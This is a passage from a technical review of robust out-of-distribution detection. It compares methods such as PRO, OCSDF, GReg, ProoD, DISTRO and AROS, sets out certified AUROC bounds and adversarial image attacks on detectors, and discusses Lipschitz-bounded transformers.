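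Chen and colleagues use sensitivity to detect OOD images. They observe that a small perturbation usually lowers the confidence more on an OOD image than on a familiar one. Their method, PRO, replaces a detection score g(x) by the lowest score it can find nearby:

1. It computes the gradient of the score at the image.
2. It moves every colour value by a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers the score.
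3. It repeats these steps several times and keeps the lowest score.

Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.90 on a familiar image and 0.92 on an OOD image. If the search lowers these to 0.88 and 0.70, the familiar image has the higher confidence, as it should.

PRO worked best on CIFAR-10. Applied to generalised entropy, a score computed from the softmax probabilities, it raised the average AUROC from 0.903 to 0.918 on the standard network and from 0.921 to 0.950 on the robust one. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding AUROC for near OOD images on the standard network rose only from 0.813 to 0.814, and on ImageNet PRO brought little improvement for far OOD images. Chen and colleagues found that with more classes, the scores of familiar images also shift more under perturbation, which reduces the difference that PRO uses.

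They also give a theoretical reason to expect robust networks to suit this method. If the average worst-case cross-entropy loss on familiar images is below E, then the average lowest confidence under the permitted perturbations is above exp(−E), assuming that the predicted class is correct. For E = 0.3, this is 0.74. The bound limits how far the network's confidence falls on familiar images on average, but only experiments support the claim that it falls further on OOD images.

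A network's confidence can also be insensitive to changes in an unfamiliar input. In the earlier example with training points at 1 and −1 and score f(x) = x, moving the input at x = 1 by 0.5 towards the decision boundary lowers the confidence from 0.73 to 0.62. The same move at x = 10, far from the training data, leaves the confidence above 0.999. A detector that treats high sensitivity as a warning would therefore rate the OOD point as more familiar than the training point.

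PRO and RATIO also use sensitivity in opposite ways. PRO relies on confidence dropping easily when OOD images are perturbed, whereas RATIO trains the network to keep confidence low and stable around them. A uniform Lipschitz limit provides neither, because it applies equally to familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### What would a fair comparison hold fixed?

Robust and standard networks often differ in architecture, training images, augmentation and accuracy, and any of these can affect detection. They also differ in confidence. Croce and colleagues found that most max-norm-robust networks were underconfident, with an average calibration error of 21% compared with 4% for a standard network. But underconfidence alone does not explain a lower AUROC, since Augustin and colleagues found that rescaling the class scores to correct the confidence had only a minor effect on the AUROC.

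A fair experiment would vary only the radius of the adversarial training, starting from zero, and keep the architecture, images, augmentation and training schedule the same. It would repeat each setting several times, because a single run can be unusually good or bad. Max-norm and Euclidean training should permit perturbations of similar size. The researchers should choose the detection scores before seeing the test results and report each OOD set separately, since one set of noise images can dominate an average.

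Accuracy is harder to hold fixed because adversarial training tends to reduce it. Roth and colleagues tuned their penalties until all the regularised networks had the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained one. One could similarly weaken an ordinary network until its accuracy matched that of the robust one, but this might damage detection in some other way. Reporting both the overall change in AUROC and the change at matched accuracy would be more informative. The overall change would show whether robust training helps detection in practice, and the change at matched accuracy would show whether it has an effect beyond the loss of accuracy.

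Augustin and colleagues come closest to such an experiment, because their ordinary and adversarially trained networks share an architecture and training settings. But they use only softmax confidence for detection, and their tables do not show the variation between runs. As with spectral normalisation, testing the Lipschitz explanation would also require measuring how much each network shrinks the distances between familiar and OOD images.

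## Can one network resist attacks and detect unfamiliar inputs at once?

The comparisons so far tested detectors on unaltered images, but an attacker can alter an image before it reaches the detector. A detection score therefore has to both separate familiar images from OOD images and resist small perturbations. A Lipschitz limit on the score makes the resistance provable. The separation has to come from the training data and the loss, and it is still the weaker of the two properties on photographs.

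### Attacks on the detector

An attacker can perturb an OOD image until the detector accepts it as familiar, so that an animal classifier labels a car "horse" without warning. The attacker can also perturb a familiar image until the detector rejects it. Neither attack has to change the predicted class, so a certified radius for the prediction does not rule out either one.

*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) describes the usual attack, which computes the gradient of the detection score with respect to the image. The attack then moves every colour value a small step in the direction that makes a familiar image look less familiar, or an OOD image look more familiar. It repeats this many times while keeping the total change within a permitted size.

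Moderate shifts in the scores can put most pairs in the wrong order. In the earlier AUROC example, three familiar images had confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and three OOD images had 0.85, 0.55 and 0.40. If an attacker raises each OOD confidence by 0.15, only five of the nine pairs stay in the right order, and the AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.56. If the attacker also lowers each familiar confidence by 0.15, only three pairs remain in order, and the AUROC falls to 0.33. This is below the chance level of 0.5, and an attacker who reverses every pair brings the AUROC to 0.

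Stanislav Fort showed in 2022 that small perturbations could push images across the detection threshold in either direction, even with the strongest detectors of the time. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues tested 16 detectors against several attacks in 2024 and noted that most research on OOD detection had neglected this vulnerability.

Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, measured how much OOD detection worsens when an attacker changes only the OOD images, by at most 0.01 per colour value. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with softmax confidence as the score, the average AUROC fell from 0.946 to 0.245. Outlier exposure had a higher clean AUROC, 0.988, but also fell below chance, to 0.379.

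### Learning the distance to the edge of the data

The most direct way to use one constraint for both aims is OCSDF (One Class Signed Distance Function). *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) presents it for one-class classification, where all the training examples count as normal and the network must recognise anything else as abnormal. The network outputs an estimate of the signed distance S(x) from the input to the edge of the region the data occupy. The distance is positive inside the region and negative outside.

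Suppose the data fill the interval from −1 to 1 on a line. Then S(x) = 1 − |x|, which is 1 at the centre, 0.1 at x = 0.9 and −9 at x = 10. The earlier score, f(x) = x, measured distance from a decision boundary and gave the point at 10 a higher familiarity score than the training data. Both functions are 1-Lipschitz, so the improvement comes from changing what the score measures.

The signed distance also has a slope of magnitude 1 almost everywhere, but it is not bi-Lipschitz, since it gives 10 and −10 the same value. A detection score does not have to preserve the distance between every pair of inputs, as long as it preserves each input's distance from the data.

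To learn this function, Béthune and colleagues train a 1-Lipschitz network f to give high scores to real examples (y = 1) and low scores to artificial negative ones (y = −1). They use the hinge Kantorovich-Rubinstein loss,

λ · max(0, m − y·f(x)) − y·f(x),

where m is a small target margin and λ is a weight. With λ = 100 and m = 0.05, a real example with a score of 0.02 costs 100 × 0.03 − 0.02 = 2.98, and one with a score of 0.5 costs −0.5. The first term demands that both groups clear the margin. The second rewards pushing their scores as far apart as possible.

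An unconstrained network could lower the second term without limit by scaling up its scores, and Béthune and colleagues report that training then diverges. For a 1-Lipschitz network, the gap between the average scores of the real and negative examples cannot exceed the Wasserstein-1 distance between them, and this loss pushes the gap towards that limit.

Béthune and colleagues prove that the best such function gives the signed distance if the negative examples fill all the space around the data except for a gap of width 2m. To satisfy the first term, f must be at least m on the data and at most −m on the negatives. A 1-Lipschitz function can only just fall that far across the gap, so f must equal m at the edge of the data. From there it can rise inwards and fall outwards by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the second term rewards the steepest slope allowed. The result is

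S(x) = f(x) − m

on both the data and the negatives.

The negative examples come from the network itself. The training program

1. draws an image of pure noise, with every value random within the permitted range;
2. uses the network's score and gradient to estimate how far away the edge of the data is, and in which direction;
3. moves the image a random part of the way there, in several small steps;
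4. trains the network on the result as a negative example, alongside real data, and repeats.

If the noise image scores −5 and m is 0.05, the target score is −0.05, which is 4.95 higher. With a gradient of length 1, the program moves the image at most 4.95. A 1-Lipschitz score cannot rise by more than the distance moved, so the image does not overshoot the target. The random fraction spreads the negatives between pure noise and the edge. Béthune and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, which starts from a real image and keeps its label, whereas OCSDF starts from noise and labels the result abnormal.

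In two-dimensional tests, they also trained an ordinary network with cross-entropy against such negatives. The network's gradient reached a length of between 27 and 1,421 at training points, depending on the dataset. Its scores soon exceeded 1,000, so they no longer resembled distances.

For speed, the practical version updates the network only a few times per round, which Béthune and colleagues say gives up the theorem's guarantee. The trained score therefore only approximates the signed distance. The robustness guarantee still holds because it requires only that the score be 1-Lipschitz.

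### Certified AUROC

Take a familiar image x and an OOD image z, and let a higher score mean "more familiar". A perturbation of size ε can lower the score of x by at most ε and raise the score of z by at most ε. The pair is certain to stay in the right order if

f(z) + ε < f(x) − ε.

The certified AUROC is the probability that this holds for a random pair, or

P( f(z) < f(x) − 2ε ).

It needs no attack and no computation beyond the clean scores. For a score with Lipschitz constant L, the reduction is 2Lε.

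One can also write it as an integral. Let F₀(t) be the share of OOD images that score below t, and p₁ the density of the familiar images' scores. For a familiar image with score s, the share of OOD images that stay below it is F₀(s − 2ε). Averaging over s and substituting t = s − 2ε gives

∫ F₀(t) · p₁(t + 2ε) dt.

Béthune and colleagues print p₁(t − 2ε) instead, which has the wrong sign. Their formula gives the probability that f(z) is below f(x) + 2ε, so it would rise as the attack grew stronger. Their reported values fall, so the error seems to be only in the printed formula.

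For example, suppose both groups have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 and means 2 apart. The difference between a random familiar score and a random OOD score has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71.

| Perturbation size | Remaining gap | Certified AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

With the printed sign, the value at 0.5 would be above 0.9999. If the attacker could change only the OOD images, the gap at 0.5 would shrink to 1.5 and the certified AUROC would be 0.98.

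Robust detection also depends on the ratio of the gap to the Lipschitz constant, which is a poor guide to clean detection. A second 1-Lipschitz score with a gap of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has the same clean AUROC of 0.998, but its certified AUROC falls to 0.92 at a perturbation of 0.05 and to practically zero at 0.5. Robust detection requires a gap that is large relative to both the spread and 2Lε.

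### OCSDF on digits, photographs and tables

Béthune and colleagues trained a separate network on each class of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tested whether it could tell that class from the other nine. The table gives the average AUROC over the ten classes. Perturbation sizes are Euclidean distances, and every column except the first gives certified values.

| Training data | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 36/255 | 72/255 |
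|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.955 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.784 | 0.575 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.531 | 0.488 | 0.384 | 0.225 |

On MNIST, OCSDF matches Deep SVDD (AUROC 0.948), a well-known one-class method without any guarantee. Béthune and colleagues found that Deep SVDD is very sensitive to the network's architecture. A distance of 36/255 is about 0.14, the smallest radius in the earlier table of certified accuracies. The averages combine very different results for individual digits. At that distance, the certified AUROC is 0.992 for the digit 1 but 0.503 for the digit 8.

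On CIFAR-10, OCSDF's clean AUROC is already close to chance and below Deep SVDD's 0.648, so a guarantee that it won't fall much further has little value. Certified values are only lower bounds, so a value below 0.5 does not mean that an attacker can actually push the AUROC that low. Under a standard attack, OCSDF kept a much higher AUROC than Deep SVDD, especially on CIFAR-10.

In another test, a network trained on photographs of cats had to recognise dogs as unfamiliar, and its AUROC was just above 0.55. Béthune and colleagues attribute this to the Euclidean distance between pixel values, which is a poor measure of difference in meaning, as in the goldfinch and pineapple example. Even a network that learned the signed distance perfectly would have this problem. They add that convolutions that keep the gradient at length 1 are still difficult to build.

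OCSDF did better on tables of measurements, such as medical records, where each column has its own meaning. Across 19 such datasets, its average rank was 7.1 among 15 methods. Isolation forests had the best average rank, 4.5.

Even where OCSDF works, it is only a detector. It gives each input one score and does not identify the input's class, so a system that also has to classify needs further outputs.

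### A gradient penalty on the detection score

Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep an ordinary classifier and make only its detection score less sensitive. Their method, GReg, uses the energy score, which is low for familiar images and high for OOD ones. They train on familiar images and a large collection of OOD images with a loss that has three parts:

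- cross-entropy, for classification;
- a penalty on familiar images whose energy is too high and OOD images whose energy is too low;
- a penalty on the length of the energy's gradient at images that already have a suitable energy.

The gradient penalty excludes images with the wrong energy because their scores still have to change, and flattening the score around them would preserve the error. Unlike DUQ's penalty, the gradient penalty sets no lower limit on the gradient, but the energy penalty keeps the score from becoming constant by pushing the two groups' scores apart.

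The motivation is a certified radius for detection. If a familiar image has energy S(x), the threshold is γ and the energy has Lipschitz constant L around the image, then the image stays on the familiar side within a distance of

(γ − S(x)) / L,

provided that L holds that far out. With a threshold of −6 and an energy of −10, the radius is 0.2 for L = 20 and 0.5 for L = 8.

GReg does not provide this certificate for a given image, because it never computes a valid L. In a ReLU network, the gradient's length equals the local Lipschitz constant only within one linear region, whose size is unknown. An attacker can move the image into a neighbouring region with a steeper slope.

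The main experiments of Sharifi and colleagues use unperturbed images, so they measure detection without attacks. With a DenseNet-101, a common image classifier, adding the gradient penalty to energy training raised the average AUROC from 0.974 to 0.981 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.839 to 0.874 on CIFAR-100. But with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered the AUROC from 0.841 to 0.829.

A second version, GReg+, also selects which OOD images to train on. It groups them by their features and takes those with the highest and lowest energy from each group. On CIFAR-100 with the DenseNet, this selection alone gave an AUROC of 0.932, and adding the gradient penalty raised it only to 0.934.

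Both versions reduce classification accuracy. A Wide-ResNet classified 94.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after ordinary training, 88.2% after energy training, 89.6% with GReg and 83.1% with GReg+. The gradient penalty itself therefore seems harmless, and the loss of accuracy comes from training on OOD images.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation is another way to guarantee a score. It replaces every colour value by an interval, such as 0.49 to 0.51, and calculates the lowest and highest possible output of each unit, layer by layer. For example, if a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The method suits attacks with a separate limit on the change to each colour value.

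The bounds become loose because the method doesn't track how units depend on each other. If two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the method only bounds their difference between −0.2 and 0.2, although the difference is always zero. Unless training keeps such errors small, they grow over many layers until the bounds are useless.

GOOD (Bitterwolf and colleagues, 2020) trains the whole classifier with these bounds to guarantee low confidence around OOD images. Franco and colleagues note that this reduces accuracy. ProoD (Meinke and colleagues) applies the bounds only to a separate discriminator, a network that estimates the probability p_in that an image is in-distribution. It then mixes the classifier's probabilities with a uniform prediction, using the formula from the worst-case argument for distance awareness. With ten classes, if no permitted perturbation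 of an image can raise p_in above 0.2, ProoD's confidence cannot exceed 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%, however confident the classifier is.

### Randomised smoothing and DISTRO

Randomised smoothing can turn any classifier into a Lipschitz function without changing its layers. If F(x) is the classifier's probability for a class, the smoothed version G(x) is the average of F(x + δ) over Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation σ. Two similar images have almost the same distribution of noisy copies, so G is nearly equal for both even where F changes abruptly.

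The proof by Franco and colleagues starts from the slope of G in a direction v of length 1, which is the average of

F(x + δ) · (v·δ) / σ².

Since F lies between 0 and 1, the size of this slope is at most the average of |v·δ| divided by σ². The product v·δ is normal with standard deviation σ, so its average absolute value is σ√(2/π). The Lipschitz constant of G is therefore at most

√(2/π) / σ, or about 0.80/σ.

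For σ = 0.12, the bound is 6.6. It can be halved to 0.40/σ, because subtracting 1/2 from F leaves the slope unchanged and the result never exceeds 1/2 in size. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 reaches this smaller bound after smoothing. More noise lowers the constant but hides more of the image from the classifier.

To counter this, Franco and colleagues put a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, in front of the classifier. Here it removes the noise in a single step. Their system, DISTRO, combines this denoiser with ProoD's classifier and discriminator. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, averaged over several OOD collections. The attacker may change each colour value of the OOD images by up to 0.01 but does not change the familiar images.

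| Detector | Accuracy | Clean AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95.0% | 0.946 | 0 | 0.245 |
| Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 0.988 | 0 | 0.379 |
| ACET | 91.5% | 0.972 | 0 | 0.930 |
| GOOD | 90.1% | 0.931 | 0.575 | 0.781 |
| ProoD | 95.5% | 0.987 | 0.596 | 0.642 |
| DISTRO | 95.5% | 0.987 | 0.595 | 0.832 |

The true worst-case AUROC lies between the last two columns. ProoD keeps almost all of outlier exposure's clean performance and adds a guarantee above chance. DISTRO does much better under attack, but its guarantee is no higher than ProoD's because both guarantees come from the same discriminator.

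DISTRO's advantage may also come partly from a weaker attack. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the denoiser's randomness makes gradients noisy and standard attacks less effective. The networks in the table also have different architectures. When Franco and colleagues retrained the methods with a ResNet-18, DISTRO's AUROC under attack was 0.717, compared with 0.646 for ProoD and 0.652 for ACET.

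DISTRO also protects classification against attacks. When an attacker could change each colour value by up to 2/255, it classified 73.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 2.7% for ProoD. At 8/255, DISTRO's accuracy was 27.1%. It therefore resists attacks and detects unfamiliar inputs in one system, but that system uses three separate networks.

Franco and colleagues also report a "guaranteed" AUROC of 0.890 for Euclidean perturbations, but it is not comparable with OCSDF's certified AUROC. For an image with smoothed confidence p above 1/2, they prove that within a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) the confidence stays below

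p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. For p = 0.6, the limit is 0.80. Above p = 0.66 or so, it exceeds 1 and so says nothing.

They then rank both familiar and OOD images by this upper limit. A true guarantee would compare the highest possible score of an OOD image with the lowest possible score of a familiar one. Since the limit rises with p, the ranking is the same as one by smoothed confidence, except that all images with confidence below 1/2 tie at zero. The figure therefore measures how well the smoothed classifier ranks unattacked images. Computing it takes 10,000 noisy copies per image.

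### AROS and stable equilibria

Mirzaei and Mathis try to make perturbations fade inside the network. Their detector, AROS, contains a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer that changes the feature vector z continuously according to

dz/dt = h(z),

where training determines h. A point where h is zero is an equilibrium. It is stable if nearby points stay close to it, and asymptotically stable if they also move back towards it.

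The equation dz/dt = z − z³ has asymptotically stable equilibria at −1 and 1. A feature that starts at 0.8 or 1.2 moves to 1, and one that starts at −0.8 moves to −1. If the features of familiar images move to one equilibrium and those of OOD images move to the other, small perturbations die out while the two groups stay apart. But features that start at 0.05 and −0.05 end up 2 apart. A layer that follows this equation shrinks differences near the equilibria and stretches them near 0, so it does not have a small Lipschitz constant everywhere.

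To build AROS, Mirzaei and Mathis

1. adversarially train a classifier on familiar images and remove its last layer, which leaves a feature extractor;
2. fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class;
3. sample artificial OOD features from regions where these Gaussians have a very low density;
4. train the differential equation and a final two-class layer to separate real features from artificial ones, with a loss that encourages stable equilibria.

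Lyapunov proved that a linear system is asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue of its matrix has a negative real part. A further theorem extends this to small neighbourhoods of an equilibrium in a nonlinear system. These theorems apply to features and do not give the size of the neighbourhood, so they provide no certified radius in pixels. They also cannot undo feature collapse. If the extractor maps an OOD image onto familiar features, the equation takes it to the same equilibrium as familiar images.

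The evidence for AROS therefore comes from testing it against attacks. Mirzaei and Mathis report that AROS raised robust detection performance from 37.8% to 80.1% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, and from 29.0% to 67.0% with the datasets swapped. When an attacker could change both familiar and OOD images by up to 8/255 per colour value, none of the other detectors tested stayed above chance. Brau and colleagues caution that many defences have looked robust until someone improved the attack.

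The methods above all combine a way to limit changes in the score with a source of examples that keeps the two groups apart.

| Method | What limits changes in the score | Source of OOD examples | What is proven about detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCSDF | 1-Lipschitz layers | Noise moved towards the data | Lower limit on AUROC, Euclidean attacks on both groups |
| GReg | Gradient penalty | Collected images | Nothing for a given image |
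| ProoD, DISTRO | Interval bounds on a discriminator | Collected images | Lower limit on AUROC, per-value attacks on OOD images |
| AROS | Stable equilibria | Artificial features | Stability near equilibria, without a radius |

### Flagging attacks by their small margin

A Lipschitz constant can also help to detect attacks on the classifier. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, start from the fact that a small perturbation can only just push an image across the decision boundary. Suppose the clean image x is a dog with margin M(x), and the attacked image x′ gets the label "cat" with margin M(x′). The dog score was ahead of the cat score by at least M(x), and is now behind by at least M(x′). The gap between them has changed by at least the sum of the two margins. Since a perturbation of size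 ε can change it by at most √2 · L · ε,

M(x′) ≤ √2 · L · ε − M(x).

M(x) is unknown but never negative, so a detector that rejects every input with a margin of at most √2 · L · ε is guaranteed to catch every successful attack of size ε or less. This rule is equivalent to rejecting every input whose certified radius is at most ε.

The rule also rejects clean images with small margins. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 0.71, so the rule would wrongly reject the CIFAR-10 photograph that the 1-Lipschitz network classified with a margin of 0.34.

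No useful value of L is available for standard networks, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it near each input. Their simpler detector searches within ε of the input for a version with a different label, and calculates a local slope and a threshold from the change in margin. Because the search never goes beyond ε, this is equivalent to flagging the input if the search finds a different label. An attacked image always has a version with a different label nearby, the original image, but the search might miss it. The second detector also climbs from the input to a nearby point with a high margin, and flags the input if the distance to that point is large relative to the margins.

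On CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16, these detectors rejected every test image whose attack stayed within the permitted size. For 62% to 82% of these images, the local estimate was large enough for the proof to apply. Checking that condition requires the unattacked original, which a deployed system does not have, so the system cannot determine which of its rejections the proof covers.

False alarms can be very frequent. With an ordinary VGG-16 at ε = 0.5, the second detector rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training, which enlarges the margins, lowered this to 32.2% while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. Zhang and colleagues report catching every attack with a false alarm rate of 3.6%, using a vision transformer on ImageNet at ε = 0.1.

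This method does not detect ordinary OOD inputs. Its guarantee covers only inputs that lie within ε of a clean image and have a different label from it. A car that an animal classifier labels "horse" by a wide margin falls outside this guarantee, and the detector accepts it. An attacker who wants an OOD image to pass would raise its margin, because the detector treats a wider margin as safer.

A system could apply the margin rule to its class scores and a distance-based test to a separate 1-Lipschitz detection score. If the second test normally rejects scores below τ, raising the threshold to τ + ε ensures that it still rejects every OOD image it would have rejected before the attack. However, the system would then reject all familiar images that score between τ and τ + ε, as well as those with small margins. On CIFAR-10, where OCSDF's clean AUROC is only 0.574, no threshold would make such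 a system useful.

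## Does the approach carry over to transformers and large pre-trained models?

Most of the networks discussed so far were convolutional image classifiers. Language models and many newer image models are transformers, which rely on attention, and attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have modified attention to give transformers a finite bound, but the language model that is as accurate as an ordinary one has a bound far too large to certify anything. For out-of-distribution detection, spectral normalisation helped SNGP more on text than on images, although it was applied to only one layer of the pre-trained transformer.

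### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector. Vision transformers do the same with patches of an image. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for token i is a weighted average of all the values, with weights

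wᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d),

where d is the number of entries in a query.

An ordinary layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, whose largest singular value limits how much the layer can stretch the input. In attention, the input also determines the weights, so the input is in effect multiplied by itself. Brau and colleagues point out that the attention layer's derivatives therefore have no upper limit.

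A sequence of three one-number tokens, 0, c and −c, shows the problem. Suppose all three matrices equal 1, so that each token is its own query, key and value. The first token's scores are all zero, and its output is the plain average, 0. If the first token changes from 0 to a small number s, its scores for the other two become sc and −sc. The weights shift towards c, and the output becomes approximately

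s · (1 + 2c²) / 3.

The slope is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. It exceeds any proposed L when c is large enough.

If the tokens cannot exceed a certain size, the slope has a limit, but this limit grows with the square of that size. Transformers usually control the size with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. But the division magnifies tokens whose entries are nearly equal. For example, it turns (0.01, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0.01) into (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are 100 times as far apart.

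### Repairing the architecture

One fix is to replace the dot product qᵢ · kⱼ with the negative squared distance −‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖². In the three-token example with c = 10, almost all of the first token's attention weight then falls on itself, because the other tokens are far away. The slope drops from 67 to about 1. Brau and colleagues describe this kind of attention as Lipschitz, with a bound that gets worse as the sequence gets longer.

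However, the repair can fail if queries and keys use different matrices. Suppose each token's query is twice the token and its key is the token itself. With two tokens x and 3x, the first token's query is 2x, which is equally far from both keys. The derivative of the first token's output with respect to the second token is then ½ − x², whose magnitude again grows without bound as x grows.

LipsFormer, a transformer from 2023, uses cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of queries and keys and so cannot grow with their size. It also replaces layer normalisation with a version that only centres the entries, and gives less weight to each residual block. But cosine similarity divides each vector by its length, which can push two tiny vectors far apart, just as layer normalisation does. Adding a small constant to the divisor limits this effect. *Training Transformers with Enforced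 Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) warns that LipsFormer's official code may set that constant to zero, which would make a Lipschitz bound impossible. The paper adds that LipsFormer does not constrain the weight matrices during training.

Newhouse and colleagues keep the dot product but divide it by d instead of the usual √d. Dividing by √d suits random queries and keys, whose dot products have a typical size of √d, but perfectly aligned ones have a dot product of d. For d = 64, an aligned pair therefore scores 8 with the usual scaling and 1 with theirs. With their scaling and a further factor of 1/3, attention is 1-Lipschitz as long as no token's root-mean-square (RMS) size (its Euclidean length divided by the square root of its number of entries) exceeds 1.

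They also change the residual connections. In an ordinary transformer, x + block(x) can double distances even if the block is 1-Lipschitz, so twelve such steps can stretch them 4,096-fold. For a network with N layers, Newhouse and colleagues instead use

((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x),

which is 1-Lipschitz whenever the block is.

This formula also limits how much distances can shrink, which matters for detection. Each step preserves at least (N − 2)/N of any distance, by the same argument as for ordinary residual blocks. With N = 12, twelve steps preserve at least 11%. A transformer usually keeps the same number of dimensions from block to block, unlike a convolutional network that reduces the resolution, so the stack of blocks can be bi-Lipschitz. The guarantee disappears if the blocks have Lipschitz constants much greater than 1, and it does not cover a final layer that uses only one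 token's vector. Newhouse and colleagues tested accuracy and robustness, so their experiments do not show whether this lower limit helps detection.

### Constraining the weights during training

The architecture alone is not enough, because training can still increase the norms of the weight matrices. Newhouse and colleagues compared seven ways to limit them. Their preferred methods work with Muon, an optimiser that gives every update to a weight matrix a known, small spectral norm. AdamW, a more common optimiser, does not control the spectral norm of its updates in this way.

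With Muon, ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, strictly limits the norm of each weight matrix. If the learning rate is η and the decay strength is λ, each step multiplies a matrix's norm w by (1 − λη) and then adds at most η. The decay cancels the largest possible increase when w = 1/λ. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, a matrix with norm 10 loses 0.01 through decay and gains at most 0.01 from the update, so its norm cannot grow further.

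Weight decay and spectral normalisation both shrink small singular values along with large ones. A new method, spectral soft cap, mainly shrinks the large ones. It applies two polynomials in turn to every singular value σ,

σ − ασ³, then σ + ασ³,

where α sets the strength. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls by 2.7%, while one of 0.1 falls by only 0.0003%. The method therefore limits stretching without unnecessarily weakening differences that the layer already shrinks.

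Across 2,400 training runs on CIFAR-10 and Shakespeare's text, networks trained with Muon reached lower loss and lower Lipschitz bounds than those trained with AdamW. Spectral normalisation and the capping methods gave the best tradeoffs between the two.

### Two image classifiers with the same accuracy

Newhouse and colleagues compared the robustness of two CIFAR-10 classifiers, both fully connected networks rather than transformers, with a clean accuracy of about 45%. The network trained with Muon and spectral soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. As Euclidean attacks on 2,000 test images became stronger, the Muon network's accuracy fell more slowly. Its average probability for the correct class started lower but declined gradually, while the AdamW network's dropped sharply.

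These bounds use RMS size for both images and scores, whereas the certified-radius formula uses Euclidean constants. For a network that takes 3,072 colour values and returns ten scores, multiplying by √(10/3072) converts the bounds to Euclidean constants of about 0.87 and 435. With a margin of 1, the certified radii would be 0.82 and 0.0016, although the two networks may have different margins.

The two networks have similar clean accuracy, which makes this comparison fairer than many between robust and standard networks. But they were also trained with different optimisers, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference. Both reach only 45% accuracy, far below LipNeXt.

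### Language models with a Lipschitz bound

On Shakespeare's text, the constraint seemed to do little harm to performance. A transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted 60% of next tokens correctly and reached a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline. Newhouse and colleagues caution that this baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

The trade-off between a tight Lipschitz constraint and accuracy was much worse for 145-million-parameter transformers trained on internet text. The baseline was a heavily optimised version of NanoGPT, a small public language model. In the table, accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly, and the last column gives the largest value inside the network on a batch of 393,000 tokens.

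| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest internal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised baseline | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation, norms up to 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Hard cap, norms up to 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Soft cap, norms up to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation, norms up to 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation, norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

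The last model matched the baseline only after training on four times as much text, 2.8 billion tokens compared with 0.7 billion.

The bound grows so quickly because it multiplies the layers' worst cases together. With weight norms of 16, a block of two ordinary layers has a constant of up to 16 × 16 / 1.13, or about 227, where 1.13 comes from rescaling the activation function. If the block has a weight of 1/12 in the residual formula, it can multiply the network's bound by about 20. Twelve such blocks raise the bound to nearly 10¹⁶. Attention adds more, because its constant grows with the size of the tokens, and the bound must cover the largest tokens the weights allow.

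A Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to give a useful robustness guarantee. Even with a margin of 10, the certified radius would be below 10⁻²⁶², while neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart. Newhouse and colleagues note that the small internal values suggest the network operates far from its worst case. But small outputs can still change abruptly, so these values do not prove that the network is robust.

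The model with a bound of 10 also gives little protection against changes to the text. Suppose it returns scores for 50,000 possible next tokens. An RMS bound of 10 allows a Euclidean change of 10 × √50,000, or about 2,236, for each unit by which an input token moves. With a margin of 10, the bound guarantees the same prediction only if the token moves by less than 0.0032. If token vectors have an RMS size of 1, replacing a token with an unrelated one typically moves it by about 1.4, which is more than 400 times as far.

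The constraint more clearly helped training. The modified architecture failed to train without weight constraints, but trained stably with them, even without layer normalisation. Brau and colleagues likewise consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### SNGP on user requests

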